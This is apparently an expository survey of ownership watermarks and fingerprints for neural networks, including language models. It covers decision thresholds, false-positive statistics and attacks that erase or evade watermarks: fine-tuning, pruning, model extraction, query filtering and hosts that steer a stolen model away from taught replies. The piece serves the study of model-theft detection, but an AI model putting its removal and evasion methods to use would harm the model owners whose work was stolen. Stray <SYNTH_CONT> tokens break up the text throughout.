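|---|---|---|---|
| Adi, CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 |
| Adi, ten ImageNet classes | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| DAWN, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 |
| EWE, CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 |
| EWE, CelebA (photographs of faces) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

In the first row, suppose a surrogate returns 35 of the 100 taught labels and an honest network returns 13. A threshold of 10% flags both, so the honest developer is falsely accused. A threshold of 29% flags only the surrogate, and one of 48% flags neither, so the surrogate is missed. By the chance formula, an honest network matches more than 10 labels 42% of the time, more than 29 about once in 40 million, and more than 48 with a probability below $10^{-20}$.

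Raising the threshold from 29% to 48% therefore adds almost no protection against chance false positives, while more stolen models go undetected. The higher threshold makes sense only against another source of false positives, such as the one Liu and colleagues studied, in which accusers deliberately build a trigger set to incriminate honest models. They consider the midway threshold the most sensible in practice.

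Calibrating the threshold on reference models gives a predictable false positive rate. Suppose the judge tests $r$ reference models and sets the threshold at the highest accuracy among them. A new reference model from the same population is equally likely to take any rank among the $r+1$, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most $1/(r+1)$. This bound is about 9% with ten reference models and 3.2% with 30. To lower it to one in a million, the judge would need 999,999 reference models.

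The same argument applies to new surrogates made the way the judge's were, but a thief can choose a harsher method. Liu and colleagues made their surrogates by gently fine-tuning a copy of the source model on the source model's own labels. Such a copy stays very close to the source model and probably keeps more of the watermark than a network trained from scratch on the source model's answers. A threshold based on such copies will miss many models stolen by other methods.

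The midway threshold is not chosen to give a particular error rate. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, it was 29% on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on the ten ImageNet classes, with the same number of triggers and classes. By the chance formula, the lower threshold produces about 1,600 times as many false positives. Its false positive rate is still only 40 in a million, but the judge would not know this from the averaging rule alone.

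No threshold separates every surrogate from every reference model in the last row of the table, which shows EWE (the scheme Lukas and colleagues call Jia) on CelebA. The lowest-scoring surrogate matched fewer labels than the highest-scoring reference model, so any threshold low enough to catch every surrogate would also wrongly flag at least one of the judge's reference models.

Liu and colleagues want the judge to fix one threshold for all claims before any claim arrives, which stops an accuser from choosing a convenient one. To do so, the judge has to train a source model and create a trigger set. Lukas and colleagues, however, conclude from their measurements that the threshold has to suit the model and data set. A judge could meet both requirements by publishing a calibration procedure in advance and applying it to each case, but would then have to train or collect suitable reference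 models every time.

### How little a few reference models prove

The earlier formula for the upper limit at 95% confidence, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, comes from solving $(1-q)^n = 0.05$ for $q$, the true false positive rate. Here $(1-q)^n$ is the probability that none of $n$ independent reference models raises an alarm. The limit is 9.5% for 30 models and 13.9% for 20. If one of the 30 raises an alarm, the limit increases to 14.9%.

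An owner has to test 59 reference models without a false alarm to put the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate below 5%. A limit below 1% takes 299 models, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. No one will train that many, so any claim of such a low rate has to rest on a calculation, such as a binomial tail probability, and on the assumptions behind it.

How much extra keys help depends on the correlation between checks on the same model. Lukas and colleagues' 100 keys on 30 models make 3,000 checks. If these were independent and none raised an alarm, the upper limit would be 0.1%. If instead the correlation between two checks on one model is $\rho$, and there are $c$ checks on each of $n$ models, they provide roughly as much information as

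$$\frac{nc}{1+(c-1)\rho}$$

independent checks. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 checks are worth about 275, and the upper limit rises to 1.1%. With a correlation of 1 they are worth 30, and it returns to 9.5%.

Models can also be related to each other. For ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues used public pretrained networks as reference models, including five ResNets and four VGGs, all trained on the same photographs. These networks probably resemble each other more than 20 models from 20 companies would, so the limit of 13.9% is optimistic.

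The watermark in *SHield* shows how strong such correlations can be. It hides a picture in the file of a moving three-dimensional scene, and the owner checks whether the picture recovered from a suspect file correlates with the original at 0.6 or more. The 1,600 wrong-key checks described earlier all scored below 0.6, but the scores depended heavily on which of five pictures the owner had hidden. One picture accounted for 320 of the checks, and 318 of those scored at least 0.4, while none of the other 1,280 did.

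An unmarked file yields a flat block of the hidden picture's average colour, and for some pictures this block correlates with the original. The correlation on unmarked files ranged from 0.029 to 0.368 for the four colour pictures tested. A picture with strong enough differences between its colour channels would exceed the 0.6 threshold, and the test would then flag every unmarked file. More checks with the same five pictures could not reveal this problem. *SHield* recommends screening each picture when the owner registers it.

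The exact threshold mattered little in *SHield*. The researchers picked 0.6 after looking at scores from all 150 of their marked models, which could have biased the result. They then kept it unchanged for 16 scenes held out from a separate calibration set. On these scenes, the highest score without the right mark was 0.498 and the lowest score with it was 0.815, so any threshold between the two would have given the same verdicts. A threshold based only on the other 14 scenes was 0.657, which falls within that range.

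### Allowing for uncertainty in the threshold

Sun and colleagues set a threshold that accounts for uncertainty about reference models. They watermark a language model by training it to end its answers to mathematics problems with sentences that follow one of four secret patterns of meaning. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it 100 new problems and counts the answers that end with one of these patterns. Models that didn't learn the patterns from the source model might still use them occasionally, and no formula gives the frequency.

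They tested three unmarked models on 100 problems each and found no matches. From 0 matches in 100, the upper limit on the match rate at 95% confidence is 2.95%. Pooling the three models would have given 0 in 300 and a limit of about 1%, but they chose not to pool because the models might have different rates. They then used Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the total of $n$ independent yes-or-no outcomes exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/n}$. For a false positive rate of at most $\alpha = 0.001$, the threshold is

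$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln\frac{1}{0.001}} = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5$$

or 22 matches after rounding up.

This calculation is cautious, since the exact binomial tail would allow a threshold of only ten at the same match rate of 2.95%. The higher threshold caused no missed detections in the tests, because the marked models matched on at least 96 of 100 problems before any modification. Even a model trained on a marked model's answers, only 5% of which were about mathematics, matched on 57.

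The assumption about the match rate is less secure. In a version of the watermark for medical questions, unmarked models matched on 7, 10 and 6 of 100 questions, well above the 2.95% estimated from mathematics questions. If the true rate is 10%, a threshold of 22 still keeps false positives at about 0.03%. But ten matches in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to 16.4%, and at that rate the test would flag 8.6% of unmarked models. Sun and colleagues' procedure gives a threshold of 35 when applied to the medical results. Their marked medical models, with 94 to 96 matches, would still have been well above it.

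The 300 answers also provide little evidence of how models differ, because they come from only three models. If none of the three has a match rate above some value, up to 63% of all models could still exceed it, at 95% confidence. Three models are enough to show that the patterns are uncommon in mathematical answers, but a model whose developer happened to prefer similar closing sentences could still produce many matches.

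The comparison in Sun and colleagues also shows how a threshold set too high can cause a false negative. Scalable Fingerprinting, an embedded watermark despite its name, teaches a model 1,024 secret replies. The rule they applied to it allows for a third of the replies to match by chance, so it requires 401 matches. The unmarked models matched none. After the researchers removed 20% of the weights from one marked model, it still gave 362 of the secret replies, but the test failed to detect the watermark. For their own watermark, Sun and colleagues calculated the threshold from the unmarked models' results. That method would have set the threshold here at 63, and the test would have detected the watermark.

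A very small probability in the verdict can also be misleading. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for image generators that requires no embedded mark. The owner keeps some training images secret and checks whether a suspect model reconstructs them unusually well. For each image, a calibrated cutoff should produce a false hit at a chosen rate. The test then counts the hits and flags the model if the binomial probability of getting at least that many by chance is below one in a million.

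Suppose the owner has 5,000 secret images and sets the cutoff for a false hit rate of 1% per image. An honest model should produce about 50 hits, and 88 are enough for a positive verdict at a false positive rate of one in a million. If the calibration is slightly wrong and the honest model's true hit rate is 2%, it will produce about 100 hits and be wrongly flagged roughly nine times out of ten. The large number of images makes the test sensitive to small errors in the cutoff as well as to theft.

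Jiang and colleagues reduce this danger by also requiring that the suspect differ clearly from public reference models in how well it reconstructs the images. These models must have an independent origin and must not have been trained on the secret images. If they are similar enough to the suspect, the comparison should reveal any error in the cutoff that affects all models alike.

### When most suspects are innocent

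The earlier example of 1,000 classifiers, ten of them stolen, showed that most accusations can be false at a false positive rate of 5%. A stricter limit changes this. If the watermark is intact in all ten stolen copies, so that the test catches every one, the average results are:

| False positive rate | Stolen models flagged | Honest models flagged | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
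| 5% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| One in a million | 10 | 0.001 | 99.99% |

At one in a million, the owner would have to repeat the whole exercise about 1,000 times to expect a single false accusation.

The stricter limit misses more stolen copies if thieves have partly erased the watermark. Suppose each stolen copy returns each taught label with probability 30%. With ten classes, the threshold of 16 for the 5% limit still catches practically all ten copies, while the threshold of 28 for the stricter limit catches about seven. An owner screening 1,000 suspects should usually still choose the stricter limit, because a threshold of 16 would mean investigating or accusing about 40 honest developers (the exact false positive rate is 4.0%).

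Bayes' rule gives the general relationship in terms of odds:

$$\text{odds of theft after a positive test} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

In the screening example, the odds before the test are 10 to 990. If the test has no false negatives and a 5% false positive rate, a positive result multiplies those odds by 20, to roughly one to five. If the owner tests a single suspect and other evidence already makes theft as likely as not, the same result raises the odds to 20 to one, a probability of about 95%. A positive result at a threshold that is useless for scanning a public collection of models can therefore be useful evidence in a specific dispute.

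An owner whose only evidence about the false positive rate is 30 reference models that all tested negative has to allow for any rate up to 9.5%. At 9.5%, screening 990 classifiers that were not stolen would produce about 94 false alarms. In the even-odds dispute, a positive result would multiply the odds of theft by about 10.5 instead of 20, making the probability of theft about 91%.

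## False negatives when a stolen copy is modified or filtered

A thief with a copy of the source model escapes the owner's test if the copy's watermark accuracy falls below the decision threshold while the model stays accurate. Many changes that lower watermark accuracy are routine engineering, such as training the model further on new data or compressing its weights to run it more cheaply. A thief can also leave the weights alone and interfere with the owner's queries or the model's answers.

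### Why a watermark can fade while accuracy survives

A watermark uses capacity that the ordinary task does not need, so embedding it lowers accuracy only slightly, and removing it may also have little effect. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes on the thief's data, which contains none of the owner's secret pictures. That training does not reinforce the label "automobile" for an abstract image, so the network keeps giving that label only if the weights that produce it happen not to change much.

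Pruning sets to zero the weights that seem to contribute little to the task, and some of these may carry the watermark. Quantisation stores every weight at lower precision. In the earlier example of a bit stored in three weights, embedding left the weights at about (0.12, 0.07, 0.41) and the sum at +0.05, so the bit read 1. Rounding the weights to the nearest 0.1 gives a sum of +0.10, and the bit still reads 1. Rounding to the nearest 0.2 gives (0.2, 0, 0.4) and a sum of −0.08, so the bit reads 0. Owners guard against this by training until the sums are well away from zero.

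In re-marking, the thief embeds a second watermark with a new key, which may disturb the weights that carry the first. In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) added five new marks to language models that already carried their watermark, and could still detect the original in all four models they tested.

Filtering works because trigger images tend to look unlike anything a customer would send. A thief who recognises one can return a random label and answer everything else normally. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, found all eleven watermarks they tested vulnerable to this attack.

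In the scheme that Lukas and colleagues call Jia, the owner trains the network to process trigger images and ordinary photographs in similar ways inside its layers. The same weights should then matter for both, so that erasing the watermark damages the model.

### Eleven schemes and 29 attacks

Watermark designers usually tested robustness against a few attacks of their own choosing. Lee and colleagues examined eleven schemes and found that the designers of ten had tested them against at most three of six known attacks. In 2021, Lukas and colleagues ran the same tests on eleven schemes, using image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

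The study used 29 attacks. Seven alter each picture before it enters the network, for example by blurring or compressing it. Fifteen change the weights, through fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation, re-watermarking and related methods. The other seven train a new network on the source model's outputs. For the attacks on the weights, the owner had two-thirds of the training images and the thief had the remaining third. An attack succeeded if it brought watermark accuracy below the scheme's threshold and lowered test accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

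Because each scheme has its own threshold, raw watermark accuracies are hard to compare. Lukas and colleagues therefore rescaled them so that a perfect match stays at 1 and the threshold $\theta$ always falls at 0.5. For a raw accuracy $x$, their formula amounts to

$$S(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-x}{2(1-\theta)}\right)$$

If a surrogate matches 62 of 100 positions on CIFAR-10, its rescaled value under Adi and colleagues' scheme, with a threshold of 0.1504, is 0.78, well above 0.5. Under Uchida and colleagues' scheme, with a threshold of 0.5798, it is 0.55, so the watermark barely survives. Values below 0.5 are less informative, because a surrogate that returned none of Adi and colleagues' 100 labels would still score 0.41.

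An owner can embed a watermark more or less strongly, and a thief can attack it more or less aggressively. Lukas and colleagues treated these choices as a game in which the thief's payoff is the surrogate's test accuracy if the attack succeeds and zero if it fails. If the best attack on a weakly embedded watermark leaves a model with 94% accuracy, and the best attack on a strongly embedded one leaves 92%, the owner chooses strong embedding and the thief gets 92%. A scheme counts as robust if the owner has some setting for which every attack fails.

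This rules out poor configuration as the reason a watermark failed, at least within the few settings tested. For Adi and colleagues' scheme, the owner chose between two learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights.

None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. Removing a watermark lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most about three on ImageNet. Altering the input images often lowered watermark accuracy but rarely removed the watermark. Blurring removed the Adi and Noise watermarks on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

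Changing the weights was much more effective. On both data sets, every watermark was removed by at least one such attack, except Jia's on ImageNet. DAWN differs from the other schemes because a thief has to train a surrogate on the service's answers before there are any weights to change, and that training could already remove the mark. An attack that trains a new network did remove Jia's mark on ImageNet, but it reduced accuracy more than for any other scheme. This is some evidence that tying the watermark to the task helps, though on CIFAR-10 the same scheme's mark was removed with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

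The results also depended on whether the thief knew the scheme. Uchida and colleagues' watermark survived every change to the weights except one, which Lukas and colleagues had designed against schemes that store bits in weights. Testing only the standard modifications would not have revealed this weakness.

No single published attack removed every watermark on both data sets, but a combination of two attacks did. A thief could therefore succeed without knowing which scheme the owner had used. Lukas and colleagues write that one attack removed all eleven watermarks on CIFAR-10, but their results table shows that DAWN's watermark survived it.

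Computing costs would not have deterred many thieves, though labelled photographs were scarcer than computing power. Training an ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, which Lukas and colleagues priced at 43 dollars, and most changes to the weights took far less time.

### What a single pass or fail hides

Each attack can be run at several strengths, measuring how much accuracy the model loses and how much watermark accuracy it keeps at each one. Plotting one against the other shows how much model accuracy a thief has to lose to erase more of the watermark. One watermark may fade as soon as an attack begins, while another stays intact until the model has lost four points of accuracy and then collapses. A pass/fail test with a limit of five points would count both as failures and hide this difference.

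Lukas and colleagues plotted each scheme's result against the best attack on it, then looked for schemes that no other scheme beat on both measures. These were Jia, Content and DeepMarks on CIFAR-10, and only Jia on ImageNet. A pass/fail table would not have shown these differences, since all eleven schemes would have had the same result.

The number of false negatives can depend as much on the threshold for proving ownership as on the attack. Lee and colleagues embedded eleven trigger-set watermarks, several of which the other study also used, in classifiers for five data sets. They then fine-tuned the 55 marked models on data without trigger images. If a model must still give at least 10% of the labels it was taught for the trigger images, fine-tuning removed the watermark from 19 models. If it must give at least 80%, fine-tuning removed the watermark from 36. The 17 models that account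 for the difference had kept between 10% and 80% of their labels, so they count as false negatives only at the higher threshold.

The table gives the share of taught labels that some of these models still returned after fine-tuning:

| Scheme | MNIST (handwritten digits) | GTSRB (traffic signs) | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 51% | 51% | 60% | 100% | 26% |
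| Unrelated | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Noise | 6% | 84% | 99% | 0.4% | 94% |
| DeepSigns | 11% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 0% |

A low figure counts as a removal only if the model also stayed accurate, so Lee and colleagues' totals exclude models that lost more than five points of accuracy. Even so, the figures within a row vary widely. If Noise had been tested only on CIFAR-10, for example, it would have seemed almost impossible to remove.

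For Adi and colleagues' scheme, an 80% threshold would miss four of the five models, but it is far stricter than needed to rule out chance matches. If labels are drawn at random from 100 classes, the probability that a reference model matches 26 or more out of 100 is below $10^{-28}$. The CIFAR-100 model, which lost nearly three-quarters of its watermark, would therefore still be easy to recognise at a sensible threshold.

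Lee and colleagues also tested a thief who knows the owner's method but not the secret pictures. This thief generates imitation triggers and trains the copy to stop responding to them. On CIFAR-10, the share of trigger labels retained fell from 99% to 17% for Unrelated and from 99% to 4% for Noise, although both watermarks had resisted ordinary fine-tuning.

Some watermarks are weak from the start. Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with Jia's watermark returned only 15.5% of the taught labels before any attack, which they considered too low for an ownership claim. The watermark would have passed the 5.2% threshold that Lukas and colleagues measured for the same scheme and data set.

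### Language models after ordinary changes

Recent watermarks for language models often survive the changes that an honest user might make. Most of them rely on secret prompts and the replies the model was trained to give. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned four watermarked models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions and answers. Their own watermark, iSeal, and Instructional Fingerprinting, which is also an embedded watermark despite its name, still passed every check. An older watermark that relies on a trigger word passed between 73% and 76% of checks. iSeal also passed every check after they stored the weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

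In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report similar results for a method that generates the weight changes for a new watermark directly from a written description. They tested 300 descriptions on each of 15 models. Between 96% and 100% of the marks worked at full precision, and 94% to 100% worked at 8 bits. Most models also kept their marks after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. A mark counted as working if the trigger made the answer significantly more similar to the intended reply, which is easier to achieve than an exact match.

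Models that handle both pictures and text give a less encouraging picture. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, embedded Instructional Fingerprinting in two of them, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and measured the share of secret queries that still produced the taught reply:

| Change to the model | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 67% | 61% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 32% | 50% |
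| Fine-tuning, four data sets | 9% to 24% | 11% to 33% |

These results may not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, since the models and training data were different. However, both teams used Instructional Fingerprinting as a baseline for a new method, so they had little reason to tune it for the best result.

A watermark that has lost most of its replies may still identify the model, because the owner needs only some of them to match. Suppose 9% of the replies survive, each independently of the others, and the owner needs two matches. The owner would miss the copy 57% of the time with 16 secret prompts, but less than 0.01% of the time with 128. In practice the replies probably tend to disappear together, which makes 128 prompts less reliable than this calculation suggests.

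Developers also commonly modify models by merging, which combines the weights of several models into one. If a developer averages a watermarked model with another that started from the same weights, the result keeps only half of the change that embedded the watermark. Whether the taught replies survive depends on how much margin the owner built in. MergePrint chooses secret prompts to withstand merging and then trains the model on them. The resulting prompts look unnatural, which is a drawback when the copy is in hostile hands.

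### A host who interferes with the check

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* that testing fingerprints with fine-tuning, merging and different prompts gives little evidence of how well they work against a thief who is trying to avoid detection. Their thief runs the stolen model as a service and controls everything between the customer's question and the answer. The thief knows how the owner's scheme works but not the secret prompts, and has no other model of equal quality to use instead.

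Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes. Eight embed a watermark, and the other two, RoFL and ProFLingo, are fingerprints. They measured the share of secret queries that failed to identify the model, and the quality that customers lost, averaged over tests of instruction-following, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Their main results for the eight watermarks were:

| Watermark | What the owner accepts as a match | Queries that failed | Quality lost |
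|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Keyword anywhere in the answer | 100% | under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | Reply anywhere in the answer | 95% | under 6% |
| Perinucleus | Reply anywhere in the answer | 100% | under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | Very similar wording | 100% | under 10% |
| FPEdit | Reply anywhere in the answer | about 90% | about 10% |
| EditMF | Keyword in any answer to four rewordings | about 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | almost none |
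| MergePrint | Taught reply | 100% | almost none |
| Domain-Specific Watermarks | Statistical pattern in the wording | 65% | 8% |

A model that has memorised a secret reply tends to be unusually certain of it, so the host can notice the reply and steer the model towards other words. MergePrint, RoFL and ProFLingo use unnatural prompts, which the host can easily tell from real questions and refuse. Domain-Specific Watermarks avoids fixed replies by slightly favouring certain words in answers on one subject, but some of that preference also appears in answers on other subjects, where the host can learn it.

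Owners cannot easily fix the first weakness by teaching the replies less firmly. Nasery and colleagues point out that a model forgets less confident replies more readily during ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the watermark against one kind of false negative therefore makes the other more likely.

A looser check reduces false negatives. In one trial with Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest form of interference defeated every query when the owner required the exact sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model writes) at the start of the answer. It defeated 80% when the owner compared the opening text, and 38% when the owner looked for the keyword anywhere in the answer. More elaborate interference defeated most queries even with the keyword check. A looser check also gives unrelated models more chances to match, so the owner has to recalculate the false positive rate.

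The paper's abstract says that the attacks bypass authentication completely for all ten schemes. But its summary of results gives 100% for only eight of them, with 94% for EditMF and 65% for Domain-Specific Watermarks, and some of the 100% figures apply only to the strictest check. Even with a failure rate of 95%, the owner may still detect the copy. With 128 secret queries, about six of Chain & Hash's replies survived the attack. If the owner had drawn each reply at random from 256 words, and no answer from an unrelated model contained more than one of those words, six matches would occur by chance about 13 times in a million.

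The evidence is stronger still for Domain-Specific Watermarks. After the attack, 35 of 100 answers still showed the pattern at a level that an unmarked model should reach about once in 100 answers. The answers share the same favoured words, so they are not fully independent, but an owner who counted results across all 100 would very probably still recognise the copy. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that repeated queries strengthen the check, but add that a host who sees many of them might work out the subject and block it.

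iSeal, published two months later, is a watermark designed for a thief who controls the service. A trusted registration authority draws a secret key, which fixes the random weights of a small separate network, the encoder. The encoder turns a short news text into a coded string, and the owner trains the language model to recover the text from that string. To check a suspect, a judge sends a coded string to the service and measures how closely the answer resembles the original text. Someone who steals the language model does not get the encoder.

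The model also learns to give its answer in a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols so that a decoder can correct errors. If the code expands 20 symbols to 30, the decoder can correct any five wrong ones. The code protects against replaced symbols better than deleted ones, because a single deletion shifts every later symbol and can look like many errors. The judge can tolerate some further errors because the comparison is by similarity.

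Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal passed 100% of its checks in tests on 12 models against more than ten attacks, while earlier methods fell as low as 0% when the host deleted, added or replaced words. They also considered a thief who learns one secret prompt and its answer during a court case and gives them to a second thief, who trains a copy to forget them. iSeal still passed 99.8% of checks on average across four models. Instructional Fingerprinting failed within the first few rounds of this training, because forgetting one of its prompt-answer pairs tends to erase the others.

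These results answer part of the problem that Nasery and colleagues raised. Xiong and colleagues tested alterations to finished answers, along with extra randomness in the choice of words, but the hosts in Nasery and colleagues' study could steer the model away from the taught reply while it was writing. Xiong and colleagues also did not test a host who refuses strange queries, which matters because iSeal's coded strings look nothing like ordinary language.

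Zhao and colleagues tested a host that screened incoming questions, compared the stolen model's answers with those of a small unrelated model, and substituted the small model's answer whenever something looked wrong. On their two models for pictures and text, the host flagged fewer than 5% of normal queries but blocked every secret query for Instructional Fingerprinting. Their own fingerprint, which uses ordinary questions about slightly altered photographs and produces sensible answers, still matched on 86% of queries for one model and 85% for the other. With the same host, an iSeal judge might never receive the stolen model's answer to decode, and error correction cannot repair an answer that the stolen model did not produce.

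## False negatives when a surrogate is trained on the model's outputs

A thief who copies the source model's weights also copies the watermark and then has to remove it. In model extraction, the thief instead trains a separate network, the surrogate, on the source model's answers, and the watermark transfers only if those answers carry it. The owner's test can therefore miss the surrogate even if the thief never tried to evade detection.

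### What a surrogate learns from ordinary queries

A watermark stored in the weights has almost no chance of surviving model extraction. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, the owner uses a key to read the watermark's bits from one particular layer. A surrogate trained from random weights can copy the model's outputs without reproducing that layer, so about half the bits will match by chance. If the thief chose a different network design, the layer may not have the right number of weights for the key.

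Trigger sets have a different problem. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate it with a network that receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also teaches it to answer 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. Writing $R(z)$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, the network answers 1 when this sum is positive:

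$$R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1$$

For ordinary inputs the sum simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is the task. For $x_2 = -1$ it equals $x_1$, so the answer is 1, as taught. A thief who queries the network only with ordinary inputs and trains a copy on the answers gets

$$0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1$$

For the inputs 0.7 and 0.6, the original's sum is 0.30 and the copy's is 0.32, so the two agree. But for 0.7 and −1, the original gives 0.70 and the copy gives −0.33. The copy learned the task without the watermark because none of the thief's queries activated it.

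Unusual queries can transfer some of the watermark to the surrogate. *DeepTracer* tests Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10. When the thief queried the source model with altered versions of a few training photographs, the surrogate gave the taught label for 10.26% of the trigger images, about what chance would produce. When the thief used a large pool of other public photographs, the rate was 43.78%, and the surrogate was only five percentage points less accurate than the source model. Some of those photographs were probably as unlike the source model's training data as the trigger images were, so its outputs for them carried part of the watermark. The rate fell to 25.18% when the thief saw only the top class instead of the probability of every class.

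### Extraction against eleven schemes

In their 2021 comparison, Lukas and colleagues found extraction more effective than changing the weights or altering the inputs. The most practical version was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a public network already trained for another task and trains it further on photographs labelled by the source model. This removed all watermarks but DAWN's on CIFAR-10, and all but Noise and Blackmarks on ImageNet. Training the network afterwards on softened labels, which makes it less certain of its answers, removed all eleven watermarks on both data sets.

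Training the surrogate from random weights was slower and slightly less effective. Jia and colleagues' watermark survived on both data sets when the surrogate had the same design as the source model, but it disappeared on CIFAR-10 when the design was different. Lukas and colleagues suggest that this watermark sits in the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges. A network trained from scratch on the source model's outputs has to learn those features and may learn the watermark with them, whereas a pretrained network already has its own early features.

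On ImageNet, transfer learning took 23 hours on one GPU and cost about $10, compared with $43 for training from scratch. The thief also needs photographs from the same domain as the original training data, but not their true labels. On CIFAR-10, about 5,000 photographs were enough for transfer learning, while training from scratch took at least 20,000. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000, or roughly two-fifths of the training set. When the thief had only photographs from another domain, most watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet surrogate was too inaccurate to count. Owners of models trained on data that is hard to collect, such as medical scans, are therefore better protected than these results suggest.

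### Entangling the watermark with the task

Jia and colleagues trace these false negatives to the way networks learn a trigger set. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits and to give a chosen answer whenever a white square appeared in the corner. Different neurons responded to the marked and unmarked digits, so the network had in effect split into two parts, and a surrogate trained on its answers to ordinary queries copied only the part that handled unmarked digits. Their remedy, Entangled Watermark Embedding, makes the network use the same neurons for marked and unmarked images.

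The owner picks a source class and a target class, say "1" and "9", adds a small square to pictures of the first and labels them as the second. During training, the owner measures how well each layer separates these marked pictures from ordinary pictures of the target class. If $z_i$ is the layer's activity for picture $i$ and $g_i$ is the group it belongs to, marked or ordinary, the measure is

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\; g_j=g_i} e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

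The fraction compares a picture's closeness to its own group with its closeness to all pictures, and $T$ controls how much the nearest pictures dominate. If the two groups form separate clusters, the fraction is close to 1 and $S$ is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and $S$ is about 0.69. The owner sums $S$ over the layers, multiplies the sum by a weight $\kappa$, and subtracts the result from the usual training loss, so lowering the loss mixes the groups. Batches of marked and target-class pictures alternate with ordinary batches, for which $\kappa$ is zero.

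To test the method, Jia and colleagues had each source model label its own training data and trained a surrogate of the same design on the answers. The table gives the share of marked pictures that received the taught label, after subtracting the share for an unmarked model:

| Data | Ordinary trigger set: source model | Ordinary trigger set: surrogate | Entangled: source model | Entangled: surrogate |
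|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 98.76% | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.67% | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.90% | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% |

Across the six combinations of dataset and network tested, surrogates kept an average of 38.39% of the entangled watermark and 5.77% of the ordinary one. The low figure for CIFAR-10 mostly reflects weak embedding, since the source model returned the watermark label for only about a quarter of the pictures. The CIFAR-10 figure also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points, so some surrogates probably kept very little of the watermark.

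Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence, even on CIFAR-10. That level of confidence might support a claim against a single suspect, but it is too low for screening many models.

Later attacks exploited the way the trigger pictures are made. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, note that an entangled trigger is an ordinary picture with something added and a new label. The network must therefore change its answer somewhere between the ordinary picture and the marked one. The thief does not know what the owner added, but can scramble the whole region around ordinary pictures:

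1. Take a small set of ordinary pictures, 5% of the data in the CIFAR-10 test.
2. Alter some of them strongly in the direction that most confuses the network, and give them random labels.
3. Reset the network's last layer and train on both the altered and the unaltered pictures, while pushing the last layer away from its earlier values.

Xiao and colleagues used this removal method on a CIFAR-10 model with an entangled watermark, cutting the watermark's success rate by 91.25% and the model's accuracy by 0.54%. They applied it to the marked source model, but a thief can do the same to a surrogate because the thief trained it and has its weights. Xiao and colleagues also tried eight older removal methods, but none removed every watermark they tested. The entangled watermark had seemed more robust than it was because the attacks used against it were suited to other schemes.

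The team's replacement watermark teaches the network an extra class made of varied pictures from outside its task. Because these are not altered versions of ordinary pictures, the attack has no nearby decision boundary to disrupt. At least 70.15% of the watermark survived extraction followed by the new attack. However, the same team designed both the attack and the watermark meant to resist it, and an attack aimed at the extra class might remove more of the watermark.

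### False answers in the thief's training data

The scheme in *DAWN* falsifies a small share of the source model's answers before they reach customers, and leaves the model itself unmarked. A customer who trains a surrogate on those answers also trains it on the false ones, which then serve as the trigger set.

For each query, DAWN computes a keyed hash, a string of 256 bits that looks random to anyone without the key. It treats the first 128 bits as a number and falsifies the answer if that number is below $r \times 2^{128}$, where $r$ is the intended share of false answers. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the most probable classes to produce a wrong one. The same picture always gets the same answer, so repeating a query reveals nothing, and customers who pool their queries get the same false answers as a single customer would. The owner records each customer's false answers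 and publishes a commitment to them. The owner can then trace any later match to the account that collected the data.

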